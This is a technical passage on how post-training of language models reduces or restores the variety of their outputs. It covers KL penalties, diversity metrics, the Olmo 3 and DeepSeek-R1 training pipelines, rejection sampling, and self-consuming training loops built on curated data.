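Here Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. When the rewards are equal, A, B and C still keep their old ratio, so forward KL doesn't make C any more likely. But it responds more gently to small gaps in reward. With C at 1.1 and β = 0.01, A and B keep about 4.9% and 3.0% of the probability, compared with about 0.02% combined under reverse KL. The model still produces C 92% of the time. This may partly reconcile the two positions, since forward KL can preserve noticeably more variety without making all the good outputs likely.

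Some recent training methods drop the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites reasoning models trained successfully at large scale without it, with rules to check their answers. Such rules are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less reason to stay near the reference model. Dropping the penalty also means the developer no longer has to keep a copy of the reference model in memory. The same paper describes the KL penalty as a last resort, which limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't repair it.

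When jokes A, B and C have equal rewards, the penalty is the only term in the objective that favours a mixture of the three over joke A alone, so nothing favours the mixture once the penalty is removed.

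## Measuring and restoring variety in a model's outputs

Checking whether a model has lost variety requires measuring how much its answers to the same prompt differ. The usual measures often give conflicting results because each is sensitive to a different kind of difference.

### An effective number of jokes

The original joke model has four possible answers, but it tells D so rarely that "four" overstates its variety. An effective number is the number of equally likely answers that would be just as varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compute it from the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

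collision probability = Σ p²
effective number = 1 / collision probability

For the original model the collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365, so the effective number is 2.74. Another version uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is:

effective number = e^(−Σ p × ln p)

The result is 3.13, because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. The table compares the original model with one that no longer produces D and one that has collapsed onto A.

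| Model | A | B | C | D | From collisions | From entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.74 | 3.13 |
| D removed | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 2.49 | 2.70 |
| Collapsed | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

Both numbers fall even when the model loses its only bad joke, so a lower number doesn't always mean the model got worse. The formulas also need a rule for when two answers count as the same. This rule is easy to write for four fixed jokes but harder for long essays, which almost never match word for word.

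### What the common measures miss

The oldest approach counts distinct word sequences, usually of one to five words. It takes little compute and detects repeated stock phrases, but it counts a paraphrase as something new. Sentence embeddings handle paraphrases better. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and variety is measured as the average distance between the lists.

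Word-sequence scores and embedding distances can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories from a later version of Olmo 3 used more varied language than stories from the base version, but were more similar to one another. The word-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The average distance can also be the same for a model that alternates between two unrelated jokes and one that tells dozens of loosely related jokes. The Vendi score distinguishes these cases by estimating the effective number of different outputs. The software builds a table of similarities between every pair of answers, divides each entry by the number of answers, and computes the resulting table's eigenvalues, which add up to one like probabilities. The score is e raised to their entropy. Two identical jokes score 1, two unrelated jokes score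 2, and two jokes with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4, because their eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1.

The Vendi score cannot detect differences between texts that their embeddings do not capture. Karouzos and colleagues also ran a classifier that checks whether two texts contradict each other, and it found logically distinct plots among stories with similar embeddings.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, requires answers that a program can check, but no embeddings. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question half the time. Both succeed on 50% of single attempts, but with 16 attempts per question the first stays at 50% and the second reaches almost 100%. Useful variation between attempts raises pass@k,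 but finding two different proofs of the same result does not.

Some measures combine variety with quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers in a set and divides by the highest possible total. On one set of real user prompts, a model with only a billion parameters scored 23.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 21.1%. The small model gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10, while GPT-5.4 gave 27.0 with an average of 4.7. Many users would prefer GPT-5.4's set, so variety and quality are better reported separately.

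### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues could trace the loss through training because the developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint from every stage. The researchers tested 13 of these checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories, and questions on which people's values differ. Each checkpoint gave 16 answers per prompt under the same sampling settings, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers.

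One checkpoint was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through fine-tuning on examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The other six, the RL-Zero models, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

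| Line | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | RL | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 in both of the longer lines. On school mathematics it ended at 1.3, so 16 answers had little more variety than a single answer.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to their training examples. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million examples for Think, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its variety first fell to 38% of the base model's and then recovered to 62%. DPO later removed most of that recovery. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared existing models and didn't train new ones on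 altered data. Think and Instruct also differed in other ways, including Instruct's second round of fine-tuning.

RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety even though it had no KL penalty to favour a mixture of good answers, presumably because training stopped well before it reached the narrow optimum. The amount kept also depended on the type of reward. Rewards for following instructions left 99% of the base model's variety, and rewards for code that passes tests left 88%.

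### What the lost variety bought

The RL-Zero models produced varied outputs but performed much worse than Think and Instruct. They solved 50–61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the variety of those stories had fallen by 63%. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

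Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The researchers' comparison of all answers with correct ones, described earlier, gives the share due to narrowing instead:

share due to narrowing = fall among correct answers / fall among all answers

If the distance fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.08 among correct ones, the share would be the second fall divided by the first, 0.12/0.20, or 60%. The measured share was 57–64% in mathematics, between the results reported earlier for checkable instructions and short programs. It was below 10% on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, although Think's correct solutions there were still quite alike when compared by program structure.

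A program can check the answers for only six of the 15 tasks. The method therefore can't divide up the loss of variety for stories, or for one set of questions about contested values on which Think lost 78% of its variety. Narrowing could also do the most harm on these tasks, since the lost answers may include legitimate opinions.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, repeated attempts also become less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy in school mathematics by 24 points for the base model but only 0.4 for Think. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of algebra problems. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 15 points for the model whose correct answers were twice as varied, and by 7 points for the other.

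### Models that vary too much

Fine-tuning on examples caused the largest losses of variety in Olmo 3, but Skobelev and colleagues show that it can also correct a model's variety. They also show that some models are too varied to begin with. To compare a model with the people it should imitate, they divide its collision probability by theirs. A ratio of 2 means that the model's effective number of answers is half that of people, and a ratio below 1 means that the model varies more than people do.

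They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Small training sets could make the ratio worse, and for the model that started near 1 it rose as high as 2.2 before recovering with more examples.

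On programming problems, two of the four models wrote programs that varied more than people's did, and the other two wrote programs that varied less. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four closer to the human level of variety. Some of the excess variety may have come from errors, because the human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

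Errors in a model's probabilities can make its answers look either less varied or more varied than people's. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and repeated training runs produce models that split 60:40, sometimes one way and sometimes the other. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 instead of 0.50, so this kind of random error makes them look less varied than people. The opposite error can occur when a model starts with nearly equal probabilities for all answers but people have a clear favourite. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the human and model collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, for example, the gap is at most 0.1.

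This seems to conflict with Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), who found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that models' outputs became less varied as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. But their fine-tuning examples were less varied than the pretraining data, while the survey answers were as varied as the population. In a controlled test, they fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics, and models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. So the variety of a fine-tuned model's outputs mostly matches that of its training examples.

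### Asking for several answers

The easiest way to restore variety is to change the prompt. Verbalized sampling, which produced the varied coffee jokes mentioned earlier, asks for several answers together with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical response to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, while the most typical response to a prompt asking for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. They compared verbalized sampling with asking for one answer at a time and asking for a plain list of five. The scores below are average embedding distances across several models, as percentages.

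| Task | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as single requests, but asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 89% of that gain on jokes and about 60–65% on stories and poems. Human raters, who scored variety from 1 to 4, saw little difference between lists of jokes (2.93) and verbalized sampling (3.01), so someone who only wants a few different jokes can leave out the probabilities. For stories, the raters saw almost no benefit from a list (2.76, against 2.74 for single requests) and a clearer one from verbalized sampling (3.06).

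A user can also ask for answers with a probability below a chosen limit, such as 0.01. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits produced more varied answers. The model generates these probabilities as part of its text, so they needn't match its real output distribution.

Asking a model for a list of answers can lower their quality. When Liu and colleagues asked models to list every answer they could think of, the average number of distinct answers in 50 rose from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Quality also declined towards the end of each list, and the answers were shorter. Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss of quality with lists and with basic verbalized sampling, though it was smaller in larger models.

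The extra variety can improve training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems with each type of prompt, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. The model's accuracy on three tests was 27.2% before fine-tuning. It fell to 26.1% after fine-tuning on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with lists and 32.7% with verbalized sampling.

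### Training that keeps minority answers

A developer can also change the training objective, either by altering the reward, as MARA does, or by altering the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, begin with a population in which 80% prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability and β is 0.1, the best distribution favours the majority answer by e^(1.39/0.1), about a million to one.

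Their remedy, soft preference learning, splits the KL divergence into two sums, Σ p × ln p and −Σ p × ln p_ref. The first is the negative of entropy, so penalising it encourages variety. The second discourages outputs that the reference model finds unlikely. The usual penalty gives both the weight β. Soft preference learning gives the first its own weight, α, and the best distribution becomes:

p_best ∝ p_ref^(β/α) × e^(reward/α)

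When α equals β, this is the ordinary formula. With α at 1, the two answers in the example return to a ratio of 4 to 1. For the four jokes, with β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the probabilities are about 0.430, 0.333, 0.236 and, for the bad joke, 0.001. The effective number from collisions is 2.84, compared with 2.49 for the model that only lost D.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. It gave a better balance of quality and variety than raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities. It outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% on hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, but did worse on easy and medium problems. A large α also preserves rater error. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training data, and it is hard to tell how much of that disagreement was a real difference in taste.

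*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes a method that lets the developer directly choose the mixture of views in a model's answers. An AI judge places each answer on a scale between two opposing views, and training penalises the model when the overall mixture departs from the target. In two small trials, this brought the mixture closer to the target while a reward on a different set of values still took effect. Choosing the target is as much a political decision as a technical one.

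Springer and colleagues start earlier, during pretraining. A language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and characters, and the new model learns to predict both tags and text. In fine-tuning, tags come before each example answer, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it still produces varied tags. In use, the model writes a set of tags and then an answer that fits them.

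A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 8.30 for variety in stories, compared with 8.56 for the base model and 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. The method thus avoided about 85% of the loss in variety from ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no change in average accuracy on standard tests. The benefit was much smaller when only the fine-tuning data had tags, or when the model answered without writing tags first. The method is therefore useful to developers who are about to pretrain a model, but not to those who already have a finished one.

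### Can lost variety be recovered without retraining?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made while a model is in use can't by themselves solve the problem. Their main evidence is an experiment in which the Think models had to answer without reasoning first. Variety stayed low on nearly every task, and accuracy fell by up to 32 points. The reasoning format is therefore an unlikely cause, but the experiment doesn't show what asking for several answers would do.

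Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, because verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety in one of their tests. Springer and colleagues are less optimistic after trying brainstorming prompts and requests for several different stories on Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. Both approaches increased variety, but neither restored it to the level of the base versions. These results are compatible, since recovering two-thirds of the variety still falls short of the base model.

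Sampling settings look less promising than prompts. Suppose the collapsed joke model, with A at 0.98 and B and C at 0.01 each, can also produce 10,000 nonsense answers with a probability of 0.00000001 each. Together these make up 0.01% of its output. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. B and C rise to about 4.6% each, but nonsense rises to about 46%.

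Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found this pattern in real models. Acceptable next tokens were mixed with unacceptable ones far down the ranking, so a filter that keeps only the top of the ranking either discards good options or admits bad ones. When the researchers instead used an AI judge to remove only the unacceptable candidates for the first two tokens of each answer, the average embedding distance was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter.

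Experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that heavy training can remove a model's ability to give other answers, as well as its tendency to give them. They trained models to favour one side in everyday decisions that involve cultural values, such as individual choice against group loyalty. The models soon chose that side almost every time. With more training, they no longer chose the other side even when explicitly instructed to, and often could not identify which answer expressed it.

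A small amount of further training on identifying the two sides raised both abilities from near zero to over 90% in a Llama model, which mostly kept its default preference. The prompts for the two tasks were similar, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, the abilities returned so quickly that the earlier training probably hadn't erased the model's knowledge of the other view. A better prompt may be enough for a model that only has a narrow default, but if training has gone so far that the model can't follow the prompt, it needs at least some retraining.

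### Testing a model

A person who wants to judge a model's variety can do it with modest resources.

1. Choose prompts from the intended use. Liu and colleagues found that the most varied model changed from prompt to prompt, so a general ranking is a poor guide. Include some prompts with many good answers and some with answers that a program can check.
2. Decide what to compare the model with. People's answers are best when the model is meant to represent people. Otherwise use the base model or the previous version.
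3. Draw at least 16 answers to each prompt in separate conversations, with the same sampling settings for every model. Even then, an answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from 44% of such samples.
4. Score quality first, and measure variety both with and without the bad answers.
5. Group the remaining answers by their main idea and count matching pairs. If 16 jokes consist of nine As, five Bs and two Cs, then 36 + 10 + 1 = 47 of the 120 pairs match. The collision probability is about 0.39 and the effective number about 2.6. For longer texts, add an embedding distance or a Vendi score, and read a sample to check that the numbers make sense.
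6. Ask for a list of five answers, and then explicitly for an alternative that never appeared. If the model supplies it, users can get it with a better prompt. If the model repeats its usual answer, try a few other wordings before concluding that it needs retraining.

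## Selecting generated works for further training

Rejection sampling fine-tunes a model on selected outputs. It requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, but no policy gradient. The first round of training helps only if the developer can tell them apart well enough. Over many rounds, even a slight preference in the selection can determine what the model produces.

### One round

A round usually has five steps.

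1. Generate several outputs for each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Check or score each output.
3. Keep every output that passes, or only the best one or few for each prompt.
4. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
5. Fine-tune on what remains.

For reasoning, this method goes back to STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

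The rule in step 3 matters because keeping only the highest-scoring joke in each group of four is much stricter than keeping every good one. Suppose the model produces C 15% of the time and a reward model scores C slightly above A and B. The rule picks C whenever it appears in the group, which happens 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%, of the time. The next model then produces C 48% of the time, the one after that 93%, and the third more than 99.9%. The size of C's lead makes no difference, so even a lead caused by noise in the reward model could have the same result.

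Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. If the developer keeps one copy of each passing joke, the training set contains A, B and C once each, and a model that matches those proportions exactly tells each joke a third of the time. This suits jokes, but it would distort a set of simulated survey answers, where the proportions matter. Similarly, the developer can cap the number of answers kept per question so that easy questions don't fill the training set. With 16 attempts per question and no cap, a model collects about 14 correct answers to a question it solves 90% of the time and fewer than two to a question it solves 10% of the time.

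Checking only the final answer also lets in bad reasoning. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest. A quarter of its guesses, or another 20% of all the questions, will be right by luck, so half of the examples that pass will contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

### Selected outputs in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Newer models have long overtaken it, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls R1's documentation the clearest account of how to train such a model. The textbook also mentions that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same recipe.

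Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, mostly on questions with checkable answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

To fix this, the team had R1-Zero answer thousands of prompts several times and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. The team wanted reasoning in the first person because users find it more engaging, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we". A model trained on selected examples learns their style as well as the skill they show, including habits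 that nobody chose, such as the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models.

The team fine-tuned a model on these examples to produce a first version of R1, then used reinforcement learning to produce a second. From the second version, they sampled several answers to each of many reasoning prompts and kept only the correct ones. Programs checked some answers, and an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared others with a reference answer. The team also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples. Roughly 200,000 more covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and some of these came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek does not mention removing duplicates in its account of this stage.

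The table gives the exact counts, which put slightly more than 600,000 examples under reasoning. The last column follows from the first two.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens per example | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
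| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

General material makes up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens. If every token counts equally in the loss, this material has much less influence on the model than it would if every example counted equally.

Fine-tuning on the full set produced a third version, and a second stage of reinforcement learning produced R1. The team used learned reward models only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The next table shows four test scores across the stages. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

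| Test | First examples | First RL stage | 804,745 examples | Second RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

Training on the first set of examples made the model's output more readable but left it 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which the team attributes to the set's small size. Training on the large set raised the AIME score by 4 points and the code editing score by 19, but lowered the Chinese exam score by 5.5. The effect of the selected reasoning can't be isolated from these figures, because the team added the other material at the same time and credits that material with the gains on code editing and AlpacaEval. The first stage of reinforcement learning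 improved mathematics scores far more than the selected examples did.

### How good the checker must be

DeepSeek could check most answers against a known solution, but many developers can't, and their models are bad at identifying their own best outputs. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. Its top answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. At least one of its top 50 candidates was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among the 50 gave an accuracy of only 19.2%.

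The researchers also worked out how good an outside checker has to be. They considered questions with two possible answers and an unlimited supply of generated examples. In this setting, the new model learns the right rule if correct answers outnumber wrong ones after the selection:

(1 − error rate) × keep rate for correct answers > error rate × keep rate for wrong answers

Here the error rate is the share of wrong answers before selection, and a keep rate is the share of answers of one kind that the checker lets through. Solving for the error rate gives a threshold:

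threshold = keep rate for correct answers / (keep rate for correct answers + keep rate for wrong answers)

With no checker, both keep rates are 1 and the threshold is 50%. A mediocre checker that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones raises the threshold to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, so the generator can be wrong more often than right and still supply useful training data. If the generator's error rate is above the threshold, the new model learns the opposite of the right rule.

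Feng and colleagues then returned to the eigenvalue task with checkers that kept every correct answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. With no checker, a new model trained on 10 million generated answers was worse than the original, which was trained on 200,000 computed ones. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. Reuse began to help at a threshold of about 0.65, where the checker kept about 54% of the wrong answers. This raised the share of correct answers in the training set only from 20% to about 32%.

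The formula predicts a stricter requirement than this, since a generator that is wrong 80% of the time should need a threshold of 0.8. The results differ possibly because wrong eigenvalues vary, whereas wrong answers to a two-way question are all the same and so reinforce each other.

A stronger model isn't always better at selecting training examples. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and trained new models on summaries selected in several ways. Selecting with Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked no better than selecting at random. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a model that beat the original. The researchers suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn, and note that it also added articles the original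 model hadn't trained on. Selecting the summaries closest to the human ones worked best. Training on an eighth of the generated summaries, selected this way, produced a better model than training on all the human summaries.

The threshold, adapted to similarity scores, had ranked these checkers correctly. A developer can therefore compare checkers before paying for training by having people mark a few hundred of the generator's outputs and then calculating the two keep rates. In simulations with a weak checker, about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than larger sets.

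A checker that passes this test once may still be unsafe to use repeatedly. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, generates data from its estimate, and retrains on the data points that a checker accepts. The checker accepts a point if it lies close enough to what the checker's estimate predicts. This reduces random error but pulls the model's estimate towards the checker's, and over many rounds the two converge.

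Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10 and the checker's estimate is 10.5. A model that starts at 12 will improve until it reaches 10.5. A model that starts at 10.1 will get worse as it moves towards 10.5. A stricter checker changes how fast the models reach 10.5, but they still end there.

Yi and colleagues also trained a simple image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own outputs. With a checker, the digits became sharp and almost as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, but without one they degraded and lost variety. The generator improved because the checker supplied information that the 500 images didn't contain.

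### When users' choices become the training data

Jokes and pictures may have no correct answer for a checker to approximate, in which case they can only be judged by what people like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users of the image generator Midjourney chose to enlarge, so a model trained on it learns their preferences without a reward model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when each model in a series trains on the outputs people chose from its predecessor.

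In their analysis, the model draws K outputs and a user picks one, with odds that depend on the rewards:

P(pick output k) = e^r(k) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + … + e^r(K))

For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model then reproduces the distribution of picks exactly. When K is large, the sum at the bottom is close to K times the average of e^reward, so a round of picking and retraining gives:

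new probability = old probability × e^reward / average of e^reward

Each further round multiplies by e^reward again and rescales. After t rounds:

p_t ∝ p_original × e^(t × reward)

This is the formula for the best distribution under reward training, with t in place of 1/β. So t rounds have the same effect as perfect reward training with β = 1/t, even though nobody has calculated a reward or a penalty. The implied penalty weakens with each round.

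The table applies this to the four jokes, with rewards of 1 for A and B, 1.1 for C and 0 for D.

| Round | Equivalent β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.508 | 0.305 | 0.168 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.477 | 0.286 | 0.236 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.414 | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.000 |
| 13 | 0.077 | 0.370 | 0.222 | 0.408 | 0.000 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 0.790 | 0.000 |
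| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Each round multiplies the ratio of C to A by e^0.1, or about 1.105. A starts out 3.33 times as common as C, and ln(3.33)/0.1 is just over 12, so C overtakes A at round 13. When users choose among only four jokes, selection is weaker and C doesn't overtake A until round 17.

The bad joke is practically gone by round 5. After that, the process mainly amplifies a slight preference for C until C displaces the other jokes. An ordinary check on variety would not reveal this early, because the effective number of jokes, calculated from collisions, rises from 2.74 at the start to 2.88 at round 10 as C catches up with the others. By round 30 it has fallen to 1.54.

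Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^reward rises in every round by at least:

(K − 1)/K × variance of e^reward / highest possible e^reward

The average reward keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward. In the long run, the variance in reward falls to zero, and the model produces only the top-scoring outputs. Outputs that tie for the top score keep their original proportions relative to each other, but only because the proof assumes unlimited samples.

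The researchers tested this on a generator of small pictures in ten categories. In each round they drew 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, using an image classifier in place of users. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In another test the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the category. The classifier was more confident about some categories than others, and the categories' shares of the output drifted further apart over the rounds.

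The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning in stages. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Real training stops well short of the best distribution for each stage, but if all 26 stages had reached theirs, the result would have matched that of a single stage with a β of about 0.00004.

### What original data protects

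Adding original data to every training set limits the movement. Suppose that the training set has λ parts of curated data to one part of original data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), then after any number of rounds:

KL(new ‖ original) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

With K = 4 and one part curated to four parts original, λ is 0.25 and the limit is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39 nats.

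Picking one of four outputs can make any given output at most four times as common. Suppose an output has already reached four times its original probability. In the next training set, the curated fifth contains it at no more than 16 times the original rate, and the other four-fifths contain it at the original rate. Its overall rate is therefore at most 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4 times the original, so its probability can't rise any further. The same limit applies to every output, so the divergence can't exceed ln 4.

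The jokes are even better protected than this because four-fifths of the training set always has the old proportions. A can never fall below 0.40 or B below 0.24, but D can't fall below 0.04 either. Even with a large K, the model settles at about 0.501 for A, 0.301 for B, 0.155 for C and 0.043 for D, so hundreds of rounds of users' choices reduce D, the bad joke, only from 5% to 4.3%. A developer who wants to protect the other jokes without keeping the bad one has to check the original data too.

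Less original data leaves more room for improvement. In the test that rewarded the classifier's confidence, the researchers also tried a mixture of two parts real pictures to one part curated pictures. The ten categories stayed about equally common, and the average confidence still rose before levelling off.

### Users who disagree

The analysis so far gives all users the same reward function. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add a random term to each candidate's reward to represent differences between users and inconsistency within one user. If retraining uses no original data, the model still ends up producing only the outputs with the greatest average appeal, and tiny changes in reward can alter which outputs survive. If outputs A, B and C have equal rewards, all three survive, but raising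 C's reward by 0.001 eventually eliminates A and B.

Original data removes this sensitivity if it makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training set, or 75% when users choose among four outputs. The model then converges to the same mixture wherever it starts, and a small change in the rewards changes the mixture only slightly. This condition, which also appears in the bound on the KL divergence, is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

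The random terms are independent from one candidate to the next, so they don't describe groups with steady and opposite tastes. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, do consider this case. Each choice follows one reward function with probability q and a conflicting one otherwise, and no original data enters the training set. Under their assumptions both kinds of favourite survive, and the share of the first kind ends up between two limits:

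(q − κ) / (1 − κ) and q / (1 − κ)

Here κ is roughly e^(−gap), where the gap is how much lower each group scores the other group's favourites than its own. This assumes the gap is the same for both groups. Suppose people who love puns make 60% of the choices, people who love dry jokes make the rest, and the gap is 3. Then κ is about 0.05, and puns end up as 58% to 63% of the output, however rare they were at the start. If the gap is only 0.5, the limits widen to 0% and 100%, so the result doesn't restrict the share of puns at all.

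The proof needs a large K, two sets of favourites that don't overlap, and a nonzero starting probability for each set. It also assumes that every other output becomes less probable in each round. Alternating between preferences can preserve two extremes and lose a compromise that would have pleased most people fairly well. Suppose two equally large groups give their own favourites 3 and the other group's 0, and both kinds of favourite start out equally common. A joke that both groups score at 2 will disappear, although the favourites average only 1.5. If both groups score it at 2.5, it breaks the assumption and takes over completely.

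### Preferences that follow the model

People's tastes may also change with what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents each output as a list of features, such as tone or topic, and users' preferences as a list of weights on those features. After each round, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs. A model that produces many puns therefore makes its users like puns more, and they then select more of them.

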